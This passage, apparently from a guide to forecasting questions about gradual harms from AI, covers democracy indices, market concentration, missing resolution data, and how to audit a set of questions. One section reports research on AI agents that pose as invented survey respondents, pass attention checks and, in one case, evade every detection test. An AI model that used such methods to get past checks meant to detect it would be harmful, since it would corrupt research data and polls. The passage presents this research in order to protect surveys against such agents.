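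The experiment is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The 95% interval for the effect on democracy ratings is −0.11 to 0.02, so a moderate bias remains possible. That interval also overlaps heavily with the one for restaurants, so it is hard to conclude that experts set aside their pessimism only when rating democracy. Above all, Little and Meng worry about standards that shift over a decade, and changing the order of questions tests the effect of a passing mood.

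The choice of source can determine the answer to a forecasting question. The ruling party lost the US presidential election of 2024, which counts as a good sign for democracy in Little and Meng's index. A year later, V-Dem recorded the largest one-year fall in its US democracy score in the country's history. A source based on countable events is better for a question about whether elections still remove governments, while a question about checks on the government between elections needs expert judgment.

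If experts in similar countries become stricter by about the same amount, a question writer can remove much of the bias by subtracting the median change in those countries. Between 2021 and 2025, the US liberal democracy score fell by 0.19. The median fall among the other six members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, was 0.02, leaving a gap of 0.17. A shared increase in strictness is therefore a poor explanation for the US decline. However, subtraction also removes real changes that the countries share, so if AI weakened all seven democracies equally, the gap would be zero.

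### Measuring concentration in a market

Competition regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies has an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring the shares gives large companies more influence on the result.

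Suppose that five companies own all the world's computing capacity for AI, with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The HHI is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share is 25% and the HHI rises to 900 + 625 + 400 + 625 = 2,550. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, which here is 2 × 15 × 10 = 300.

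Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, and a merger is presumed to harm competition if it leaves the HHI above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. In the 2010 guidelines, the thresholds were 2,500 and 200. This merger would meet the test for presumed harm under either version, but the market before the merger was highly concentrated only by the 2023 standard. A forecasting question should therefore specify an HHI threshold instead of asking whether a market will be "highly concentrated".

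Deciding what counts as the market is harder. Some cloud companies design AI chips for their own data centres and also buy chips from others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the five owners' chips provide 100 units of computing power. Chips made for sale provide 75 of these units, 60 from chipmaker A and 15 from chipmaker B. Chips that the two largest owners made for themselves provide the other 20 and 5.

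| Market | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to other companies | 80%, 20% | 6,800 |
| All chips, by maker | 60%, 20%, 15%, 5% | 4,250 |
| All chips, by owner | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 2,250 |
| Chips in a country where only the three largest owners operate | 40%, 33%, 27% | 3,422 |

(The last row assumes that the three owners divide that country in the same proportions as the world.)

A question on whether "the AI chip market" would exceed 2,500 could resolve Yes or No on the same facts, depending on how the market is defined. Either of the first two rows would suit someone worried about a supplier cutting off the whole industry. Ownership matters more if the worry is who can train the most powerful systems.

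Published figures often name only the largest companies and group the rest as "others". If a report gave only the top three owners' shares, the HHI could be as low as 1,925 with the remaining 25% split among many tiny companies, or 2,350 with one company holding 20% and another 5%. The criteria need to specify how the resolver treats the remainder.

The HHI measures how companies divide a market, not how much power they have over everyone else. Even if measured perfectly, it would miss influence and dependence that market shares don't reflect. An AI developer that rents all its computing power has no share in the third row, but it may have great influence over the public and depend heavily on the company it rents from. A hospital that can't switch providers is similarly dependent, even if five providers compete for new customers. The HHI also stays at 2,250 if the five owners grow from 1%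 of the economy to 20% while keeping the same market shares.

### The proposed AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index is a proposal to measure that wider power. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, treat power as a relationship, in which one group can get another to do what it wants. They start with four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society (which includes the general public). For each relationship they would measure

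- the resources that the first group can draw on, such as data or money;
- the means by which it uses them, such as passing a law;
- which actions of the second group it can affect;
- how much it changes the likelihood of those actions;
- what exerting this influence costs the first group;
- what complying costs the second.

Four groups have 12 relationships, because each group may have power over the other three. Six dimensions for each relationship make 72 entries, and dividing the technology sector into individual companies would add many more. Kim and colleagues warn against reducing these entries to one number per group, since a lot of money and a little legal authority may not be comparable.

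The index is only a concept so far. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again until their answers stop changing much. They expect the indicators to be imperfect, and give the example of counting press releases to measure influence over the political agenda. A forecasting question can't use the index until somebody publishes scores, but a panel could already use the six dimensions as a checklist.

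The proposal also has a gap that matters for gradual disempowerment, because it defines power as a relationship among human actors. A company's measured power would be the same whether its directors made the decisions or merely approved an AI system's decisions. The HHI has the same gap. V-Dem's questions cover parliament and the courts, but a president could also gain power by replacing officials who sometimes refuse orders with software that never refuses. The ratings might not change until the president used that power against an institution V-Dem covers.

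None of these measures records how much of a change AI caused, and politicians can concentrate power without any new technology.

### A question about both kinds of power

A question about concentrated power can require both a political and an economic condition. Each is a weak signal on its own because it could easily occur for ordinary reasons, so the question should join them with AND.

For the political condition, a fall of 0.10 is a sensible threshold because it is close to V-Dem's own rule for episodes, but the Liberal Democracy Index is a better choice than the Electoral Democracy Index because it includes checks on the government. The US score fell by 0.10 between 2016 and 2020, but this was only 0.08 more than the G7 median, so that period would not have met the condition. The period from 2021 to 2025 would have met it easily. Comparing 2026 with 2030 is fair because the United States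 holds midterm elections in both years.

For the economic condition, an HHI of 2,500 is equivalent to four owners with equal shares. The platform should open the question only after a research institute has published a first estimate, and raise the threshold if the market is already that concentrated.

> **Part A.** Will both the political and economic conditions below be met by the end of 2030? The **political condition** is that the US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index is lower in 2030 than in 2026, and that its change is at least 0.10 below the median change in the other six G7 countries. The resolver takes the best estimates for both years from the first V-Dem release that includes 2030. The **economic condition** is that the HHI for ownership of the world's AI chips, weighted by computing power, is at least 2,500 on 31 December 2030. The source is the first report for that date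 from the research institute named below. Companies under common control count as one owner, and rented chips belong to the company that rents them out. Chips without an identified owner count towards the total but add nothing to the sum of squares. If the published data show that either condition was not met, the answer is No. Otherwise, if either source is missing on 31 December 2031, the platform annuls both parts. **Part B.** If Part A resolves Yes, did the use of AI help to weaken a check on the US president between 2026 and 2030? The nine political scientists and constitutional lawyers listed below vote by secret ballot in June 2032 for the answer they think more likely, or "cannot tell". Judges who vote Yes must name the check, the AI system and what it did. Six votes for Yes or six for No decide the question. Otherwise the platform annuls Part B, and Part A stands.

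The platform should also ask about each condition separately. Suppose forecasters give the political condition a 30% chance and the economic one 40%. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 12%. A forecast of 20% for Part A would mean that forecasters think political and economic power tend to become concentrated together, as the argument for gradual disempowerment predicts. It wouldn't show whether they think one causes the other.

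## When the harm damages the data and the judges

Most of the questions written out so far let the platform annul the question if the source publishes nothing by a certain date. That is fair when the source fails for reasons unrelated to the harm. But a government that is no longer accountable to its citizens may stop publishing embarrassing figures, and a survey about dependence on AI may fill up with responses written by AI. The platform would then annul the question in the very cases its author was worried about.

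### What annulment does to a forecast

Suppose a harm has a 20% chance of occurring, and the data needed to resolve the question survive in 30% of futures with the harm and 95% of futures without it. The table shows the expected counts for 1,000 futures.

| | Data survive | Data disappear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Harm does not occur | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

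The platform scores forecasts only in the 820 futures where the data survive. The harm occurs in 60 of them, so the best-scoring forecast is 60 ÷ 820 = 7.3%. When the question is scored, a forecaster who reports 7.3% expects a Brier score of 0.068, and one who honestly reports 20% expects a worse score of 0.084. The logarithmic score creates the same incentive, and so does a market that refunds everyone after an annulment. A reader who takes the published 7% for the chance of the harm will underestimate it by a factor of nearly three.

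The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

published odds = true odds × (survival rate with the harm ÷ survival rate without it).

Here that gives odds of 0.25 × (0.30 ÷ 0.95) = 0.079, or a probability of 7.3%. The adjustment depends only on the ratio of the two survival rates. If budget disputes stopped the data half the time whether or not the harm occurred, the platform would annul half its questions, but the best forecast would still be 20%. So a question writer worried about a fragile source should ask whether it is more likely to fail when the harm occurs.

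### October 2025

The best-documented recent failure involves the US labour statistics that many questions about AI and jobs rely on. After a disappointing jobs report for July 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That autumn the federal government shut down for 43 days, and the Labor Department never released a full jobs report for October, according to AP's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report* (2025). McEntarfer saw "no conspiracy" in the missing report. Field staff had been on furlough for over a month, and although employers can supply payroll figures later, nobody can survey households retrospectively. The United States therefore has no official unemployment rate for that month.

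The dismissal was political and the gap came from a budget dispute, so AI caused neither. For a question about AI and jobs, the shutdown probably made little difference to the ratio, since Congress can fail to agree on a budget with or without mass unemployment. A dismissal is more likely to affect the ratio for a question about concentrated power, because a leader who is escaping the usual checks might well replace officials who publish bad news. The dismissal doesn't show that any later figure was wrong, but it is a reason to expect official data to survive less often in futures where power is concentrated.

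A gap can also distort figures that come out on time. BLS couldn't collect October's prices either. MNI, a financial news service, reports that the bureau reused September's housing prices for October, which put that month's housing inflation at zero. This made the overall price index too low and understated annual inflation for the following year.

Prediction markets still had to settle their contracts on October inflation. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, lists a contract on whether annual inflation would be 3.0%. The contract's rules tie the result to the BLS report for October and include no provision for a missing report. Yes last traded at 99.9 cents. Orrery's *The market moved* records that a contract on a monthly rise of 0.3% reached 100 cents, and Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?* lists a contract on a rise of 0.5% or more as resolved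 No. Polymarket therefore seems to have settled these contracts instead of cancelling them. BLS had reported 3.0% and 0.3% for September, so Polymarket most likely used September's inflation in place of October's. If so, a trader who understood consumer prices had no advantage over one who guessed how the platform would replace the missing figures.

Kalshi can split the payout when data are missing, and it can also postpone a contract's expiry. Robinhood's *CPI in October*, which covers inflation in October 2026, specifies that a shutdown moves the deadline to the data's release or to six months after the shutdown ends, whichever comes sooner. ClearMarket's *CPI month-over-month, November 2026* (2026) lists the same rule for a Kalshi contract. Waiting helps when figures are late, but it can't recover interviews that never took place. When they have a choice, question writers should prefer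 sources that someone can still collect after an interruption, such as payrolls, case files or server logs.

### Surveys that machines answer

AI can damage surveys more directly. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to answer online surveys as an invented person with a fixed age, income, education and home state. The agent remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. In 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch inattentive respondents, it made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. Surveys can also detect AI by setting tasks that are too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, but the agent declined 97.7% of these tasks.

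Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 such agents could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. The race was very close, so most polls would be harder to flip.

Critics replied that passing a survey is much easier than getting into one repeatedly. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that companies such as Prolific, which recruits survey participants, track each account's history and devices and look for coordinated activity. Westwood had acknowledged that an attacker would need accounts that survey companies select. The critics also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published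 Westwood's study rejected their reply.

Two later studies tried to count fake survey responses. One, a preprint funded by Prolific, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older scripted bots. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool.

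Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of these people failed any of the five best tests, while every commercial AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some of those failures may come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers, rather than from agents.

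One agent evaded detection every time. Its designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on them. Zhang and colleagues consider this a remote threat because the agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That argument holds for fraudsters who want the payment, but someone who wanted to flip a poll with 52 such agents would pay about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts accepted.

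Machine-generated answers can hide the harm that a survey is meant to measure, even without an attacker. For example, a hypothetical survey asks people whether they could get an official to reconsider a decision made by software.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they could | 60% | 45% |
| Share of responses from AI agents | 2% | 20% |
| Agents that answer Yes | 90% | 90% |
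| Published result | 60.6% | 54% |

A fall of 15 points looks like a fall of less than 7. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, but there is some evidence that agents are lenient about AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed.

Not all bad survey data comes from AI. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a test in which 96% of unreliable MTurk respondents used Indian English words when naming pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. This suggests that they were people in India, not bots. People also get help from chatbots. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which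 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though this doesn't prove that they used AI.

The safest surveys for long-running questions are of people chosen at random from a list of addresses, a method Westwood considers probably immune. These surveys cost more than online panels that anyone can join. If the organisers can afford only an online panel, they should run the same detection tests on a group of verified people every year, and replace tests once they become widely known.

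### Judges who rely on AI

A panel of judges can replace a missing statistic only if the judges are real and think for themselves. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that recruited its panel openly. It used the Delphi method, which is also recommended for choosing the AI Power Disparity Index's indicators. The researchers expected about 60 responses to the first round and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them, apparently for a $20 voucher. Some of the suspect responses had local internet addresses and correct postcodes. A forecasting question can avoid this problem by naming its judges in advance.

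Named judges may still depend on AI to read the evidence. In the earlier panel example, nine judges, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, recognised a real harm 91% of the time when six Yes votes were required. Suppose they all read the same AI-written summary instead of the whole file. The summary has a one-in-four chance of omitting the crucial evidence, and if it does, each judge has only a 30% chance of voting Yes. The panel then recognises the harm 69% of the time.

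This matters most if the harm is dependence on AI itself, because the judges live in the same society and may depend on AI too. In 2040 it may be hard to find nine experts who read a 600-page file without AI. The question writer can require the judges to do so, pay them for the extra days, and test each one with a few questions whose answers appear only in the original documents. If that is too expensive, the judges can at least use AI systems from different companies, although those systems may miss the same things.

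### When somebody gains from the answer

Reliable data can become misleading when people have a reason to influence it. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure they create to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

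The question about British bank accounts is vulnerable to both problems. If Parliament threatened to fine banks once they closed 1.36 million accounts a year over financial crime, a bank could record some closures as ordinary commercial decisions. It could also freeze accounts for months without closing them, which would reduce the number of closures but leave customers worse off. That number would then no longer be a good guide to how many people had lost access to their money.

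Forecasting questions can add to the pressure if enough money depends on them. Somebody who bets that a flight will be cancelled has a reason to disrupt it. Kalshi cautiously returned to betting on cancelled flights in July 2026 with a contract that covers New York's JFK airport rather than specific flights (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with new JFK airport wager*). A single flight is presumably much easier to disrupt than a whole airport.

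Somebody who wants a question about harm to resolve a certain way can change the outcome, the record or the judges' minds. Rules against conflicts of interest help with the last two. The inflation contract on Robinhood bars employees of the source agency and anyone with important unpublished information from trading. A panel's judges should face the same ban. Small prizes also reduce the temptation to interfere, but forecasters will then put less work into their answers.

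Secrecy helps too, but it conflicts with the need for clear criteria. Forecasters have to know how a test works, while the people whose oversight it measures must not know which files are planted. One solution is to publish the method and give the planted files to an outside body, which releases them after the question resolves.

### What to do when the data disappear

An alternative to annulment is to resolve the question to Yes if the data disappear, on the theory that a government with nothing to hide would have published them. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the 1,000 futures above, in which the true chance of the harm is 20%.

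| If the data disappear | Best forecast | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annul | 7.3% | 140 futures with the harm go unscored |
| Resolve No | 6% | 140 futures with the harm count as No |
| Resolve Yes | 24% | 40 futures without the harm count as Yes |
| Use a backup that works half the time, then annul | 14.3% | 70 futures with the harm go unscored |

Resolving to Yes gives the forecast closest to 20% here, but only because the data rarely disappear without the harm. If the data survived in 70% of the futures without the harm instead of 95%, the best forecast under this rule would be 44%, and more than half of the Yes answers would be wrong. Under this rule, a question on whether US unemployment would reach 10% in October 2025 would have resolved Yes because of the shutdown, even though the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimated the rate at 4.36%, according to MNI's *Chicago Fed Sees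 Marginal U/E Rate Rise In Oct*. The rule also gives anyone who wants a Yes a reason to stop the data from being published.

An automatic Yes makes sense only if the event that cuts off the data is itself the harm. The Universal Credit question resolves Yes if the department stops requiring an official to approve each suspension, because that would remove the oversight the question is about. It doesn't resolve Yes just because the auditors publish nothing.

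Backup sources are usually better, provided they don't fail together. A second backup that also works half the time would raise the best forecast from 14.3% to 17.3% if its failures were independent of the first one's. If both rely on the same budget, the second adds almost nothing. Even the Chicago estimate was only partly independent, because its model normally uses federal data. MNI's *Chicago Fed Suggests Small Unemployment Uptick In October* gives the estimate's usual margin of error as 0.09 percentage points, rising to as much as 0.18 after three to six months without those data. An estimate that precise can rule out 10% unemployment but can't distinguish 4.3% from 4.4%.

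Different sources also tend to give different levels, as Gallup and the Reuters Institute do on trust in the news, so a threshold chosen for one may be wrong for another. The question writer should compare the sources over several past years and set a threshold for each. The criteria should list the backups in order, with a date for moving to each one. LEAP's questions about baskets of occupations do part of this, with outside experts as the last resort. A longer list allows more questions to be resolved when sources fail, but forecasters then also have to predict which source will be used, and those who lose have more steps to dispute.

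Saving copies of past data and methods takes few resources. Econbrowser's *Betting on Shutdown at n=42.8 days* (2025), an economics blog post, supposed that September's jobs data were safe on a BLS computer unless somebody "accidentally" deleted them. An outside archive protects against deletion, and Metaculus' frozen list of occupations protects against changed definitions. Neither can supply figures that nobody collected, and a frozen method can become outdated, as a saved AI-text detector does when new models appear.

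Platforms can also resolve part of a question early. If a question about 2030 is split into yearly steps starting in 2027 and the data source fails in 2029, forecasters still have scores for two years. But a slow harm will probably produce a No in each early year, so those scores reveal little about who understands the long run.

Finally, platforms can ask whether a source will keep publishing its data on time. Polymarket ran a contract on whether the jobs report due on 3 October 2025 would appear on schedule, which drew 106 traders according to Struct. A play-money market shown in Mantic's *CPI data released for October 2025?* gave October's inflation data a 10% chance of coming out by the end of January. Accrue's *BLS delays another CPI release before 2027?* covers any missed release date up to the end of 2026. Forecasters can be good at predicting such disruptions, at least over a few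 weeks. On 18 October, Kalshi's prices implied that the government shutdown would last 42.8 days, close to the actual 43, and Econbrowser used that estimate to list the reports that would be late.

Such a forecast helps readers interpret the main one. In the example, forecasters would give an 18% chance that the data disappear and a 7.3% chance of the harm if they survive. The overall chance of the harm must then lie between 0.82 × 7.3% = 6%, if the harm never occurs when the data disappear, and 6% + 18% = 24%, if it always does. The platform can narrow this range by asking how likely the harm is if the data disappear. The right answer is 140 ÷ 180 = 78%, which brings the overall chance back to 20%. The platform could score that last forecast only with a backup source or a panel.

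The question about jobs exposed to AI originally annulled all three parts if BLS had not published its occupational survey (OEWS) for May 2030. The version below applies these rules together, giving Part A two backups and adding two questions about the source, Parts D and E. The university team and its estimates are invented.

> **Part A (backups).** If BLS has not published the May 2030 figures by 31 December 2031, the resolver uses the estimate that the university team named below makes from private payroll records. The team has published its estimates alongside OEWS every year since 2027, and they have differed from the official changes by less than 2 points. A fall of at least 7% resolves Part A to Yes, and any result better than a 3% fall resolves it to No. If the estimate lies between those values or the team has not published one by 31 March 2032, the seven labour economists vote in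 June 2032. If neither answer gets five votes, the platform annuls Part A. **Part D.** Will BLS publish national OEWS figures for May 2030 by 31 December 2031? Figures count even if they use a new method or a new list of occupations. **Part E.** If Part D resolves No, what was the main cause: a lack of money or staff, political interference, AI's effects on the survey, or something else? The same economists vote in June 2032, and the platform annuls Part E if no answer gets five votes.

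## Checking whether a set of questions leaves gradual harms out

A platform could have careful criteria and backup sources for all its AI questions and still have no questions about weakening oversight. To find such gaps, somebody has to examine its question portfolio, meaning all the questions it asks on a subject.

### The streetlight effect

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post, argues that most AI safety researchers choose easy problems over important ones. It compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys somewhere else but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is".

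Forecasting platforms have reasons to do the same. "Will an AI malfunction kill at least 100 people before 2032?" is quick to write and would be resolved from newspaper reports, while the question about British bank accounts needed years of old data and nine judges. Questions about slow harms also take years to score, and Sempere points out that forecasters on long-term questions get few chances to check their predictions and improve. People can usually choose which questions to answer, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that complex ones are less fun, though they haven't tested this. A forum comment, *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, adds that a forecasting firm could build its reputation on questions that look harder than they are.

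Good forecasters can't fix a bad choice of questions. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that most forecasting starts after somebody has decided what matters.

These incentives don't prove that platforms neglect gradual change. Metaculus has dozens of questions about jobs, and it ran an earlier AI tournament that was largely about slow-moving quantities. The tournament's 111 questions fell into four categories: economic indicators, numbers of papers, computing power and benchmark scores (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). None of these is a harm, which is reasonable for a tournament about progress. But the example suggests that platforms tend to ask about things for which somebody regularly publishes data, so the harms most likely to be left out are gradual ones that nobody measures.

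### Rigor and relevance

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. A question is rigorous if people can settle it objectively, and relevant if the answer bears on something policymakers care about. The most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. Questions that resolve next year may have little to do with the long run, which is why critics dismiss forecasting tournaments as trivial.

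They propose a portfolio that mixes questions that are easy to resolve but might not matter with questions that clearly matter but are hard to resolve. For each long-run outcome, they want several early indicators that are closely related to the outcome but not to each other. They would also use reciprocal scoring on every slow question so that forecasters get a score within days, although this risks rewarding shared errors.

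Early indicators also need to be likely enough and informative enough. Karger and colleagues put the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo below 1 in 100,000, though it would greatly increase fears of human extinction. They put the chance of naval skirmishes that kill a few people in the South China Sea at perhaps 1% to 10%, but these would hardly change anyone's view of extinction risk. Like the skirmishes, most indicators of gradual harm are relatively likely but not very informative.

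### Calculating the value of information

Value of information puts a number on this compromise. It measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question, *c*, to change their belief about an ultimate question, *U*. McCaslin and colleagues calculate it as

VOI = P(*c*) × D[P(*U* if *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × D[P(*U* if not *c*), P(*U*)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between a new probability *q* and an old one *p*:

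D[*q*, *p*] = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The result is how much the forecaster expects their logarithmic score on *U* to improve from learning the answer to *c*. The most informative question possible is *U* itself, which has a value of −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). Dividing the result by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared between people who start with different beliefs.

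One superforecaster in the study gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The forecaster thought CX30, the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, had a 0.5% chance of resolving Yes, and that a Yes would raise the risk of extinction to 10%.

1. If CX30 resolves No, the risk must be (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) ÷ 99.5% = 0.05%.
2. The divergence is 0.3666 for a Yes and 0.00015 for a No.
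3. The value of information is 0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
4. The maximum for a belief of 0.1% is 0.00791, so CX30 scores 25%.

Another forecaster might also start at 0.1% but give CX30 an 18% chance and think a Yes would only double the risk. CX30 would then score 1.2%. A rare shock can therefore score over 20 times as high as a fairly likely event that changes beliefs a little.

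### Interview questions against popular ones

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test whether interviews produce better questions than platforms do. They turned their 24 interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. For most of the platform questions, only seven of the eight superforecasters gave answers.

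Among questions resolving by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones (p = .025). For 2050–2070 they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that this could more easily be chance (p = .10). The best popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI. The best interview question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill over a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively.

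The two sets also covered different topics. Here the comparison is between all 75 interview questions and 265 from platforms.

| Topic | Interviews | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) | 20% | 12% |
| AI harms | 20% | 7% |

A question can have several topics, so these figures are shares of all topic labels. Harms were a topic of 33% of the questions in the interview set and 10% of those in the platform set.

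These results support the suspicion about gradual harms only indirectly, because the study has no category for them. One question labelled as a harm required two disasters within about five years, each causing at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The study's example of a question on society, politics and the economy is about Americans spending more time talking to AI than to people. Platforms cover that category more than the interviewees did. The interviewees had also been asked for signs of extinction, so it isn't surprising that they often mentioned harms.

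The estimate of nine times is fragile too. The researchers had shortlisted most of the interview questions for doing well in the one-minute round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Individual judgments were unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick scores and their later ones was 0.03. In the quick round, everyone gave a value of zero to a question about deep learning revenue that later ranked second. CX30's average of 3.6% depends heavily on the person in the worked example, since the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

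HS50, the shortlisted question closest to a slow harm, asked about a dramatic fall in US charitable donations or a dramatic rise in corruption or autocracy. It scored 0.26% with superforecasters and 0.25% with a separate group of experts, who ranked it last among the questions for 2050–2070. But the researchers had picked it at random from questions with poor initial ratings, and the scores measure only how informative the question is about extinction.

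A different ultimate question could change the ranking. Suppose a forecaster gives gradual disempowerment a 20% chance by 2100, gives HS50 a 40% chance, and would raise that chance of disempowerment to 30% if HS50 resolved Yes. HS50 would then score 4%. Calculating this score doesn't require resolving the ultimate question, but forecasters do need to agree on what that question means.

### How to audit a portfolio

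Nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI questions on today's forecasting platforms are about gradual harms and how many are about sudden ones, though two people could make one in a few weeks.

1. Take a list of AI risks that somebody compiled for another purpose, and mark each risk as gradual or sudden before looking at any questions.
2. Download every open AI question on a fixed date. McCaslin and colleagues left out Manifold markets with fewer than 50 traders because many were duplicates or badly written. That rule could also remove questions about gradual harms for being unpopular, so the auditors should count with and without it.
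3. Have both people code each question separately. Which risk is it about? Does a Yes require harm, or only change? Does the harm build up over time? A question about unemployment reaching 10% may resolve on a particular day, but the harm is still gradual.
4. Count a ladder of thresholds as one question, and report how many harms have at least one question. Otherwise the many questions about jobs could hide the lack of any about oversight.
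5. For each harm without a question, record whether somebody rejected the idea or nobody thought of it. If somebody rejected it, record the reason and a date for reconsidering.

High agreement between coders can be misleading if most questions are about sudden events. Two coders who each label 85% of questions "sudden" would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, they have achieved only (90 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5) = 61% of the possible improvement over chance. They should discuss their disagreements and clarify their definitions before publishing.

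If 40% of the risks on the list are gradual but only 10% of the questions are about gradual risks, the people who run the platform should be able to explain the gap. The percentages don't have to match, because some risks on the list may be far more serious than others.

Difficult questions can be recorded with a label, as in the long list of questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The questions judged most important in that list are labeled by what they are suited to, and one label is for questions that may be impossible or too difficult to resolve.

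| Question | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours spent overseeing AI | Gradual change | Suits a tournament |
| Share of GDP paid as salaries | Gradual change | Suits a tournament |
| Time between automating 15% and 60% of labour | Gradual change | May be unresolvable |
| AI persuades somebody to commit a crime for its own purposes | Event | May be unresolvable |
| Share of leading AI labs that monitor large models for deception | Company practice | May be unresolvable |

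Questions that aren't about gradual harms can also be hard to resolve, because a crime might never come to light or labs may keep their precautions secret. An audit should record why each question is hard to resolve, since secrecy and vague definitions need different remedies. The labels are also rough. According to the list's notes, the boundary between the two kinds is fairly arbitrary, and the salary question relies on a resolution council to estimate the answer. Less important questions have no label, such as one about newspapers retracting at least 25% more articles, which the list includes as a possible sign that AI propaganda is damaging public knowledge.

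### Should platforms correct the balance?

Adding questions about gradual harms could make a portfolio worse. A platform that fills every gap with whatever data it can find is still choosing questions by what is easy to measure. Prieto doubts that some measures in the Metaculus tournament had much to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest didn't have the graphics chips that AI developers use. Others counted new papers over about six months, a count that may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

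Even suitable indicators may provide less evidence than people hope. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions that have resolved out of 172 in its 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so being right about next year's indicator is little evidence of being right about 2100.

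These are good reasons to test an indicator on past data and publish the trend beside the forecast, but they don't justify leaving the harm out, because the trend is least useful when something changes. The same tournament covered AI progress, which was fast, and superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks.

Vague questions also waste effort. The crowd's average logarithmic score in the Metaculus tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site (higher is better). Prieto suggests that the questions were harder or that people put less work into them, despite the prize money. The interview method also takes a lot of resources, and McCaslin and colleagues now recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. A platform run by volunteers can reasonably decide that it lacks the resources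 for this, but it should still record what it left out.

Event questions alone can miss a serious gradual harm, because the event it causes may come after the question's deadline. If officials stop checking benefit decisions in 2028 and a scandal breaks in 2034, a question with a 2031 deadline resolves No while the harm is well under way. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a clear event. A critic could still say that event questions are enough because a serious gradual harm eventually causes an event, as when competitive pressure at Uber contributed to a crash with an exact date. The critic does have a point about indicators. If they get worse for ten years and nothing bad seems to follow, people should start to doubt them.

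### A sample portfolio

Suppose the harm is that officials stop checking an AI system's recommendations to suspend Universal Credit claims. The earlier question about planted errors tests this directly, but it won't resolve until after 2030. The portfolio below adds two indicators that will be available sooner, a panel and an event.

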